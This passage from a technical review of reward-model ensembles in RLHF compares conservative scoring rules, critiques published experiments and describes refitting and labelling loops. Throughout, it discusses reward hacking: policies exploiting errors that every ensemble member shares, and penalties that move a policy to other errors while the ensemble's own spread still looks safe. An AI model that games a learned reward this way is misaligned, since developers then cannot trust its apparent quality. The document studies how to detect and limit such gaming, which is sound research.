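For 80 pairs this is 0.61, while the median estimated variance was 0.017. The margin therefore swamped the estimate, and in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size the certificate guaranteed only that the error would not exceed the largest value possible. (The answer key was exact, so it would have been enough by itself. Afrin and Shihab used the Llama-based reward model as the second check.)

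They calculate that about 100,000 pairs would bring the margin down to the size of the variance. More pairs alone would not rescue the certificate, though. Its bound on the error among K candidates is

√(2v log(K/0.025)) + (2/3) log(K/0.025),

where v is the variance including the margin. With 32 candidates, the second term is 4.8 whatever the variance, and the largest possible error is 2. Afrin and Shihab also computed a sharper version of the bound, but even with a variance known to be exactly 0.017 it would come to 2.9.

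Measuring overstatement directly was much more informative. In the same experiment, 120 test problems were enough to estimate the benefit of five judges to within about 0.03. The result applies only to the kinds of prompts, response writer and search that the auditor tested, so the measurement has to be repeated as the policy changes.

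## Using the spread in the policy's objective

If an audit suggests that an ensemble's spread tracks its error, a developer can reduce the policy's reward for responses on which the members disagree. This conservative objective protects against errors that only some members make, but not against errors they share.

### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose J members score one response, with constant offsets removed, and let μ be the mean of their scores and σ² the variance (dividing by J). Developers mostly choose between four rules:

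- the mean, μ;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the J scores;
- a variance penalty, μ − λσ²;
- a standard deviation penalty, μ − kσ.

In this example, five members score one response at 4, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all five score another at 2. The last column shows the result for the first response if the ensemble has collapsed and its members score it at 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9. The final row is a soft minimum, derived in the next part.

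| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response | Disputed response, collapsed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Standard deviation penalty, k = 1 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 3.94 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The disputed response wins under the mean and loses under every conservative rule, but after collapse it wins under all of them. The variance is then only 0.004, so λ would have to exceed 500 to reverse the result.

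The minimum works if at least one member doesn't overrate the response. If each of five members independently overrates a bad response 30 per cent of the time, all five do so 0.2 per cent of the time, but if their errors are perfectly correlated, all five do so 30 per cent of the time. The minimum also gets lower as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, it averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

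The effect of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide every score in the example by ten, the disputed response gets 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.0304, or about 0.22, and beats the agreed response's 0.20. A standard deviation penalty doesn't have this problem, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Some code divides the squared deviations by J − 1 instead of J, which would lower the disputed response's original score from 0.88 to 0.50.

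### The soft minimum

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives one formula that contains the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Imagine an adversary who chooses a weight qⱼ for each member and wants to make the weighted average score as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights costs the adversary β times the KL divergence, so the total to minimise is

Σⱼ qⱼrⱼ + β Σⱼ qⱼ log(J qⱼ).

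Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights summing to 1, makes qⱼ proportional to exp(−rⱼ/β). Substituting these weights back gives the soft minimum:

−β log( (1/J) Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/β) ).

For the disputed response at β = 1, the adversary puts 94 per cent of the weight on the member that scored it −1. The weighted average is −0.76 and the penalty is 1.31, which add up to 0.55.

When β is very large, the penalty for moving the weights keeps them nearly equal, so the soft minimum is close to the mean score. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. The soft minimum is always at least the lowest score and exceeds it by at most β log J.

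For the values in between, we can expand the logarithm in powers of 1/β:

soft minimum = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and they are exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. For the disputed response they are accurate only when β is large:

| β | Soft minimum | μ − σ²/(2β) |
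|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | −0.52 | −2.67 |

Below a β of about 0.45, the two-term version scores the response below −1, the lowest score any member gave it. The paper acknowledges that no weighting of the members could justify this. It still recommends the two-term version for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the later terms. A builder who follows this advice can avoid the problem by not letting the penalised score fall below the lowest member score.

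The paper also sets the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in the policy's objective, so λ needs no tuning, though it notes that β and the KL weight could differ. The resulting λ can be extreme. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in much of their reinforcement learning, which would make λ equal to 50, or 100 times the value they found best for best-of-n. The soft minimum would then be within 0.02 of the plain minimum.

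### Why uncertainty should lower a reward at all

A second derivation in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* leads to the opposite rule, so uncertainty alone doesn't imply pessimism. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal and averages this over the uncertain reward. The resulting score is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β), which rises with disagreement. The disputed response would get 3.14, more than its mean.

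There are two good reasons to penalize the policy for responses on which the ensemble members disagree. First, the members may be worse than samples from the exact Bayesian posterior, so that their mean overstates quality most where they disagree. An auditor can test for this. Second, a very bad response may do more harm than a very good one does good. If the members were exact posterior samples and there were very many of them, their mean would be the right estimate of quality for every response, including one picked out by a search, and a developer who cared only about average quality would need no penalty.

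### Ensembles of policies

The same rules apply to policies trained without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, a policy πⱼ trained on comparisons implies a reward of β log(πⱼ/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. If we set that constant to zero and average the rewards of several such policies, the best combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. If we use the soft minimum with the same β instead of the average, the probability is proportional to the harmonic mean.

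Suppose two policies give one response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and both give a second response 0.18. The first response, on which they disagree, has the higher geometric mean (0.20 against 0.18) but the lower harmonic mean (0.16 against 0.18). If the two policies have become identical, the two means are equal and the ensemble adds no caution.

### Coste and colleagues' experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of conservative objectives for language model training. Their policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. In one version of the data, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They trained ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and used the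 gold model to score the policies optimized against these ensembles.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours to generate on A100 graphics processors. All three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5) improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The abstract gives the second figure as "up to 70%". With noisy labels, only the mean of the three rules eventually led to overoptimisation.

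A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale puts zero, so win rates against single reward models are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, they were:

| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
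| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the gain came from averaging. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning, where it added 7 to 8 points, although the standard deviations there were 3 to 4 points.

The reinforcement learning runs used PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the final score. The ensemble policies remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

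With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Ensembles of four and five members generally did equally well, and ensembles of three did worse.

### Why later results were less favourable

The experiment suited ensembles in one respect. The gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the policies, so the only label errors were the random flips. What a reward model learns from these flips depends partly on its seed and the order of its data, and the members can therefore disagree. Human labellers also make systematic errors, which every member can learn.

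Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, and their policies learned habits that all the ensemble members rewarded. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also cites them as finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated. In that case, taking the minimum discards most of the scores and provides little information about error. Afrin and Shihab, testing with real judges, also found no rule that reliably chose better answers than the mean.

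A penalty can also redirect a policy from one kind of error to another. Consider three responses, scored by five members with a standard deviation penalty of k = 0.5:

| Response | True quality | Mean score | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it by 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| All members overrate it by 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Good answer with ordinary disagreement | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

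The penalty makes the policy favour the second response instead of the first, but the second is no better, and the good answer drops further behind. The spread still falls, so a policy trained with a penalty can look safe on the ensemble's own measurements. A developer therefore needs a check of the policy's quality from outside the ensemble.

### Standard deviation penalties in UP-RLHF

In UP-RLHF, Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, measured against its running average:

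reward = μ − k(σ − σ̄),

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over all responses seen so far. Because σ̄ is the same for every response at a given moment, it doesn't affect which one earns more. It only prevents the penalty from lowering all the rewards together.

UP-RLHF also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate loss. The usual penalty for a sampled response is a multiple of log(π/π₀), which is negative if the policy is now less likely to produce that response than it was at the start. If training has halved the probability of a bad response but the policy still produces it, the KL term adds 0.69 times the KL coefficient to the response's reward. The separate loss uses the squared logarithm, so it penalizes changes in either direction.

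In the summarisation task, the penalty raised the gold score and lowered the ensemble's score. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the policy explored less, avoiding unfamiliar responses whether good or bad. The evidence from their second task, answering users' questions, is weaker. The gold model there had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7 billion of the reward model it was used to check, though it was trained on more data. The baseline was also a single, fully tuned reward model, so the gain could have come from the ensemble, the penalty or both.

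### Variance-aware optimisation

Instead of lowering the reward, a developer can make it more expensive for the policy to move toward disputed responses. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, do this by weighting the KL term with the variance. The policy maximises its average reward subject to

E[σ²(x, y) log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] ≤ ε.

They give the best policy as proportional to π₀ exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward. This is exact only if σ² is the same for every response. Maximising the average of R − βσ² log(π/π₀), with probabilities that sum to 1, gives

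π = π₀ exp((R − m)/(βσ²) − 1),

where m is a number chosen for each prompt to make the sum come out right. Because m is divided by σ², it can't drop out as an ordinary normalising constant would.

The difference matters when rewards can be negative. If two responses start out equally likely and have the same reward, with variances of 1 and 4 and β = 1, the corrected formula gives them probabilities of 74 and 26 per cent, whatever the reward. The published formula gives 82 and 18 per cent if both rewards are 2, but 18 and 82 per cent if both are −2, so in the negative case it would favour the more uncertain response.

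Collapse is particularly dangerous for this method. With the other rules, the KL penalty still limits the policy when the spread disappears. Here the spread multiplies the KL term, so a fall in the variance σ² from 0.8 to 0.004 cuts the penalty for the same policy change by a factor of 200. A builder could prevent this by setting a lower limit on σ². The theory also assumes that the reward estimates are correct on average and that their errors are independent from one response to the next, which rules out shared error.

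For their experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews by at most ten tokens. They used ten reward heads on one Gemma-2B-IT network and trained four policies per head with each method. Every policy maximised a single head's score, and the ensemble supplied only the spread, which they used as a standard deviation instead of a variance. They tuned the penalty so that both groups of policies moved equally far from GPT-2. A larger reward model then judged the results:

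| Policies | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-aware PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The variance-aware policies were more consistent, but they improved only a fifth as much as the ordinary ones. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, under their assumptions, the variance-aware method is no more likely than the ordinary one to leave a policy worse than it started, but these figures suggest that it is more likely to. If the scores were roughly normal, about 39 per cent of the variance-aware policies would fall below GPT-2's average, compared with 27 per cent of the ordinary ones.

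### Dividing by the uncertainty

UARD, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), divides instead of subtracting. Its score for an action is

μ / (1 + λ(aσₘ + bσₕ)),

where σₘ is the standard deviation across ensemble members and σₕ is the standard deviation across human annotators. The experiments use λ = 2 and a = b = 0.5. If the annotators agree, the disputed response from the earlier example gets 0.81 and the agreed one keeps its 2.

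Dividing never turns a positive score negative, which the paper presents as an advantage over subtraction. But it raises negative scores toward zero, so a response with a mean of −2.4 and the same spread gets −0.81 and ranks above a response that every member scores at −1. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive means. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, and roughly half of their scores are negative after centring, so UARD would need a different form for them.

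The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with ensembles that estimated long-run value instead of reward. In the grid worlds, "trap" squares paid a misleading reward. In the final 100 episodes on the largest grid, UARD's agent visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent. (Another table in the paper gives 10 and 141 for a grid of the same size, without explaining the difference.) On the smallest grid, trap visits were:

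| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured but not used in the score | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it. However, the annotators were simulated, and one of them rated trap squares much more noisily than other squares. Disagreement therefore marked the traps by design, but real annotators might all approve of a convincing bad answer.

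### Reweighting the members

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces BayesianPRM, a method for process reward models, which score each step of a solution with the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. The method trains several reward heads on one network and adds a fixed random prior function to each. A small second network, trained on held-out data, estimates how reliable each head is on the solution so far. BayesianPRM then multiplies each head's reliability weight by exp(−rⱼ/β), rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the heads' scores.

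This last step uses the adversary's weights from the soft minimum but leaves out the cost of choosing them, so for the same β and the same starting weights it is more pessimistic. With equal starting weights and β = 1, the disputed response would get −0.76 instead of 0.55. (The effect is smaller in BayesianPRM because its scores lie between 0 and 1.)

Qiao and colleagues used the method to choose the best of 16 solutions that the model InternVL3-8B wrote to problems with images. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 56.5 per cent, compared with 55.0 for an ordinary process reward model and 54.3 for taking the most common answer. Without the pessimistic reweighting it was 55.7, so that step added about 0.8 points. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.5 to 1.1 points on the individual benchmarks. They did not train a policy against the method's scores.

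The pessimistic step is meant to correct predicted chances of success that are too high. They are too high because the training labels often come from a stronger model than the one writing the solutions. But all the heads learn from the same labels, so they share this error. If every head predicts 80 per cent for a model that succeeds half the time, reweighting them still gives 80 per cent. Using labels from the model that writes the solutions would correct this directly.

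### Uncertainty from one model's last layer

Instead of an ensemble, a developer can take the uncertainty from a Bayesian linear head, one of the four methods in *RewardUQ*'s benchmark. AdvPO is a policy-training method of this kind. For a linear head with a normal prior of standard deviation τ, a standard approximation to the posterior covariance of the weights is

S = (I/τ² + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

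where δᵢ is the feature difference in training pair i and pᵢ is the predicted preference. If a new response differs from a reference response by d in feature space, the standard deviation of its reward advantage is √(dᵀSd).

In the earlier example with an answer-quality feature and a table feature, suppose there are 100 comparisons and τ = 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.24 for an answer one unit better than the reference, and 3 for an answer with three extra units of the table feature. The comparisons never varied the table feature, so its uncertainty stays at the prior level however long the head trains. Because a formula gives this uncertainty, it can't collapse the way an ensemble's spread can when the members drift together.

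The formula also takes little compute. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that it needs one run of the network and a multiplication whose compute grows with the square of the number of features. The posterior is normal, so the two-term version of the soft minimum is exact. But like reward heads on a frozen network, the formula misses any difference that the network's features don't capture.

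With either kind of uncertainty, the developer has to decide whether to assume the worst for each response or for the policy as a whole. Suppose member A scores formal responses +1 and casual ones −1, member B does the reverse, and the policy writes equal numbers of both. The minimum for every response is −1, so the policy's average reward is −1, even though each member's own average for the policy is 0. Taking the lowest of the members' averages is less pessimistic and still penalises a policy that shifts towards responses that one member scores low. The developer has to remove the members' constant offsets first, using a fixed set of reference responses.

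### Setting the penalty

The audit in the previous section provides the numbers for choosing k. The developer uses best-of-n to select responses by mean score, measures how much the ensemble overstates each one with an outside check, and fits a line to overstatement against standard deviation. If the average overstatement is 0.3 where the standard deviation is 0.2, and 0.9 where it is 0.8, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.1. The slope is a reasonable first value for k. The remaining 0.1 is present even when the members agree, so no penalty on the spread will remove it. If the slope is near zero, a penalty would restrict the policy without reducing overstatement.

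The next step is to train short runs with a few values around this one, varying the KL weight β as well, and compare them on the outside check. Both need to vary because the best policy's probabilities depend on the penalty divided by β. A penalty of 1 point makes a response about 7 times (e²) less likely relative to the others when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less likely when β = 0.1.

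Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, so it may not need precise tuning. But the variance among their ensemble members was much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so the same λ imposes a larger penalty when labels are noisy. Developers should retune λ if they change the data, the number of members or the scale of the scores.

Small ensembles also measure the spread poorly, with a relative error in the variance of about 71 per cent for five members. A policy trained with a strong penalty on the spread can learn to favour responses on which the five members agree by chance, just as it would otherwise favour responses that one member happens to score too highly.

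### What too much caution costs

In the disputed example, four members scored the response 3 or higher and one scored it −1. If the four are right and the response's true quality is 3, every conservative rule loses a point of quality by choosing the agreed response. Taking the minimum leads to this mistake most often. If each of five members independently underrates a good response 20 per cent of the time, at least one does so 67 per cent of the time.

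A penalty on the spread most affects good responses that differ from the training data, because ensemble members disagree about unfamiliar responses of any quality. Zhai and colleagues warn that their penalty may be too conservative even for good responses fairly close to the data. In the grid world, UARD's agent mostly held back until around episode 400 of 500, when the ensemble members came to agree about the route to the goal. With a language model policy, the members may never reach agreement if nobody labels the responses the policy avoids. Conservative training on a fixed set of responses can even make a policy worse, which bears on when to collect new comparisons.

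A developer can test whether the penalty is too large by reducing it slightly and continuing training. If the outside check's scores rise along with the ensemble's, the penalty was preventing real improvement. If only the ensemble's scores rise, the penalty was preventing overoptimisation.

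## Refitting the ensemble while the policy changes

An ensemble's measured spread applies to the responses the policy was writing at the time. As training continues, the policy writes new kinds of responses, on which both the spread and the error may be quite different. Developers therefore work in rounds, labeling some of the policy's latest responses, refitting the reward models and then resuming training. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reward models can become miscalibrated at high rewards because they learned from the starting policy's responses, which mostly earn low rewards. New labels help, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

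Refitting can also make the members more alike. They all learn from the same new labels, and if each refit continues from the previous weights, weight decay keeps shrinking their remaining differences. If the learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps is 0.1 for each refit, a difference that the comparisons don't affect shrinks to about 90 per cent of its original size after one refit and about 14 per cent after 20. An ensemble can therefore pass a test for collapse after its first fit and fail it 20 rounds later.

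### The steps of a round

1. Sample responses from the current policy, and keep some from earlier versions for comparison.
2. Choose which responses to label, and set some of the labels aside for testing.
3. Refit every member on the old and new comparisons together.
4. Restore the spread that the members have lost. (Some methods do this before or during the refit.)
5. Retest the ensemble on the labels set aside, using the measures from the audit.
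6. Resume policy training if the outside check is still improving, and otherwise stop.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the basic loop with one new reward model per round. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained the new reward model on the labels. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round in every design. For most designs, the gains shrank after the third round.

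Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round. The gold model both labeled the comparisons and judged the results, so, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the labels contained no systematic error that the evaluation could have revealed.

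Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds into an ensemble. The spread of such an ensemble is hard to interpret. The first-round model was not trained on any fourth-round responses, so it may disagree with the others simply because it is out of date. Refitting every member in every round avoids this problem.

### Which responses to label

Labelling only the responses on which the members disagree misses the ones that they all misjudge in the same way. Suppose the current policy writes 1,000 responses. The members disagree widely about 200 of them and agree about the other 800, but 50 of those 800 are padded answers that every member overrates. All 50 are among the 200 responses with the highest average scores. The developer can afford 100 labels:

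| How the developer spends 100 labels | Padded answers labelled, on average |
|---|---|
| Largest spread | 0 |
| Random responses | 5 |
| Random choice from the 200 highest scores | 25 |
| 40 by spread, 30 from the highest scores, 30 random | 9 |

The mixed choice finds fewer padded answers than the third option, but it also covers disputed responses and good responses that every member scores too low. The random labels also show how often the ensemble is wrong across all of the policy's output, which a sample chosen by score or spread can't show. The 40-30-30 split is only an example, and the best proportions will depend on which errors the last retest found.

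Overrated responses deserve extra labels because they do more damage than underrated ones. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, showed this with a policy that rewarded itself for answers matching the majority of its own samples. On arithmetic problems, they used the correct answers to repair some of the wrong rewards during training:

| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy |
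|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of the undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 50% of the undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| All of the undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| All of the wrongly withheld rewards | 74.8% |

Undeserved rewards were also the more common error, because when the majority answer is wrong, it appears at least as often as the right one. But in a separate test, Tan and colleagues held the total error constant and still got lower accuracy when undeserved rewards made up more of it. The rewards in these experiments came from a policy's own answers, so the effects may differ in size with fitted reward models.

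How informative a comparison label is also depends on which response the developer pairs with the high-scoring one. If both responses are padded, the label gives almost no information about padding. Pairing a current response with one from an earlier policy is more informative. Merk and colleagues describe doing this for a third of their pairs in REC, matching a flight from after the latest reward update with one from before it. They describe choosing another third by disagreement and the rest at random. But their table of settings lists half by disagreement and half at random, so the experiments may not have used the older flights.

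### Labelling by uncertainty in ActiveUltraFeedback

The largest test of repeated refitting with an anchored ensemble is ActiveUltraFeedback, the labelling system that Melikidze and colleagues built. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone, which brought no clear gain for reward models, was worse than random choice for policies. The table shows the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the responses in each dataset, and how far a policy trained on it improved over its starting point on four benchmarks:

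| Selection method | Preferred response | Other response | Policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 |
| Uncertainty only | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 |
| Large possible quality gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 |

The rule for measuring uncertainty helps explain the poor result. If the predicted rewards differ by Δ and their combined uncertainty is h, the method looks for the largest value of

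σ(Δ + h) − σ(Δ − h).

With h = 2, this value is 0.76 when the two responses have equal predicted rewards and 0.26 when their predicted rewards differ by three points. The method therefore favors responses that are uncertain and close in quality. In practice, it often picked small, erratic models, whose responses were hard to predict and frequently poor.

The method that looked for large quality gaps also seemed better for reward models, scoring 0.339 against 0.278 for random pairs. This advantage is doubtful, because the method averaged 0.282 when Melikidze and colleagues repeated it with five seeds. A second gap-seeking method fell from 0.312 to 0.277. The researchers had chosen each method's settings from up to 12 combinations by its score on the same benchmark, whereas random selection had none of these settings to tune. The repeated runs may also have used different settings. The advantage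 for policies held up better, at 0.101 over the five seeds.

The candidate responses came from 30 fixed models, so the experiment shows how to collect labels while the ensemble is being refitted, but not how well the ensemble performs when the policy changes.

### Ways to restore spread

Suppose five members have all settled on a weight of 1.3 for answer quality and zero for tables, a feature that no comparison covers. Their anchors average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Three methods could bring back disagreement about tables:

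| Method | Standard deviation of table weights | Answer-quality weights before retraining | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor penalty, trained to convergence | 1.0 | Nearly unchanged | Reward heads for language |
| Partial reset, 20% of the way to the anchors | 0.2 | Average falls to 1.04 | Policies, but not reward model members |
| Full reset of one member, to a table weight of 1 | 0.4 | One member starts again | Reward networks for simulated robots |

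If the developer keeps the anchor penalty in every refit, the members' weights move back toward their anchors wherever the data don't determine them. Pooling old comparisons with new ones keeps the weights that the old comparisons determine in place. If the developer discards the old comparisons, the weights that only they determined also move back. The ensemble's spread then correctly reflects the missing evidence, but the members lose what they learned from it.

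The matching value of the penalty falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas Melikidze and colleagues multiplied theirs by a fixed factor after each refit, choosing between 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Their main dataset has about 61,000 prompts, which makes roughly 950 refits of 64 prompts each. If the penalty is right at the first refit, it then compares with the matching value as follows:

| Refit | Matching penalty | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.999 |
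|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 950 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.39 |

With a factor of 0.99, the penalty is 37 times too strong at refit 100 and about 15 times too weak at the end. Once the penalty has almost vanished, it can't restore spread that the members lose later. Dividing the penalty by the number of comparisons is simpler and needs no decay tuning. Melikidze and colleagues did not run the loop without anchors, so their results don't show how much spread the penalty preserved.

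A partial reset works faster than a weak penalty. The developer replaces each member's weights w with (1 − α)w + αa, where a is that member's anchor, and then retrains. Retraining mostly undoes the change where the comparisons determine the weights, but the change persists elsewhere, so repeated resets bring the members closer to their anchors there. With α = 0.2, a collapsed direction recovers 67 per cent of the anchors' spread after five resets and 89 per cent after ten, provided that weight decay doesn't remove the spread between resets.

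Wolf and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to policies, starting a new round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on reward ensemble members. As with the anchor penalty, members copied from one pretrained model would need different anchors inside the network.

REC resets a member completely. Before each refit, it scores every member on the newest labels and gives the worst one new random weights. Merk and colleagues measured the effect with three seeds per version:

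| Version | Walking task | Drone task |
|---|---|---|
| REC's loss only | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With exploration bonus | 829 ± 55 | 154 ± 174 |
| With exploration bonus and resets | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

Resets more than doubled the drone score, but the version without them scored unusually low. The gain over REC's loss alone is small compared with the variation between seeds. Merk and colleagues credit the resets with maintaining diversity, but they report only task scores and don't compare the spread with and without resets.

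The choice of the worst member can also be mostly luck. In the drone task, each refit followed about ten new comparisons, so a single lucky guess changed a member's accuracy by about ten percentage points. A developer can rank members more reliably with labels from several recent rounds. The new member needs enough training before the policy uses it, especially if the ensemble uses the lowest score, because an untrained member could then cause good responses to receive low rewards at random. For members fine-tuned from one language model, a reset usually replaces only the reward head, since the other weights return to the same checkpoint.

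### How diversity changed in RLER

Spread can also persist while becoming less useful. Tan and colleagues' RLER, which trains an ensemble of policies that reward themselves, provides an example. By default, it trains two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each writes eight solutions to a math problem, and the reward for a solution depends on how common its final answer is among all 16. The policies learn from different subsets of the problems, which made them more diverse than splitting the solutions to each problem between them did.

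Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.7 to 37.5 per cent, compared with 35.3 for the best single-policy method and 38.9 for training with the correct answers. During training, Tan and colleagues measured how much the two policies' answers differed, using the same entropy calculation that separates disagreement from ambiguity in a reward ensemble. They also measured how much more accurate the pooled majority answer was than the average policy:

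| Training completed | Disagreement | Accuracy gained by pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.014 | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 0.071 | 3.7 points |
| 40% | 0.079 | 4.9 points |
| 60% | 0.071 | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 0.069 | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 0.068 | 2.1 points |

Disagreement fell only 14 per cent from its peak, but the benefit of pooling fell 58 per cent. The policies may have come to share more errors, or each may have improved so much that pooling had less to correct. Either way, a developer who tracked only disagreement would have missed most of the decline in benefit.

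More diversity didn't guarantee a better policy. With the number of solutions fixed at 16, pooling added 5.1 points with eight policies and 3.8 with two, but average accuracy was 37.2 per cent with eight and 37.5 per cent with two. When the pooled majority was wrong, the rewards used in training still had an average error of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These policies began as identical copies and became different through training, whereas reward models refit on the same labels tend to become alike. Giving each member different new data might also keep a reward ensemble diverse. The developer can do this by drawing separate bootstrap weights for each member on the new comparisons and keeping that member's existing weights on the old ones.

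### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting with a policy that stays close to familiar responses can make later overoptimisation worse, though a developer might choose such a policy in the hope of needing fewer refits. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B by direct preference optimisation, setting β higher for the more cautious versions.

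Each version then trained on school mathematics problems against the average score of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters. Those reward models had learned from general chat comparisons, and nobody refitted them. Sahoo and colleagues divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by their initial sizes, then added up the amount by which the first exceeded the second:

| β before reinforcement learning | Cumulative excess | Average spread |
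|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The excess more than quadrupled while the spread rose by only 16 per cent. But this is weak evidence that caution caused the harm. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second phase, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

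The measure is also unreliable. On this relative scale, the learned reward was below the accuracy for most of training, and the cumulative figure ignores those periods. In the run with the smallest β, the difference between the two reached about −3 million. That could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the calculation would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001. An accuracy of 36 per cent would produce roughly the reported number. The apparent advantage of the least cautious policy may therefore depend on how well it did in its first batch.

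Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that cautious training makes a policy's responses less varied and so easier to steer into the reward models' errors. Their measurements give little support to this. The three policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious one wrote the responses closest to the reward models' training data. They also prove in their appendix that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what they argue.

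The experiment trained the ensemble on general chat and then used it to score mathematics, a mismatch that a developer can avoid. A change of task like this calls for new labels and a new audit before training begins, no matter how cautious the starting policy is.

### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop is a rising ensemble reward with a flat outside check and a small spread. The members then agree on an improvement that the check can't find. Other combinations call for different responses:

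| Ensemble reward | Outside check | Spread | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Small or steady | Continue |
| Rises | Rises | Grows | Continue, but label more disputed responses |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Large | Stop the run, label disputed responses and consider a stronger penalty |
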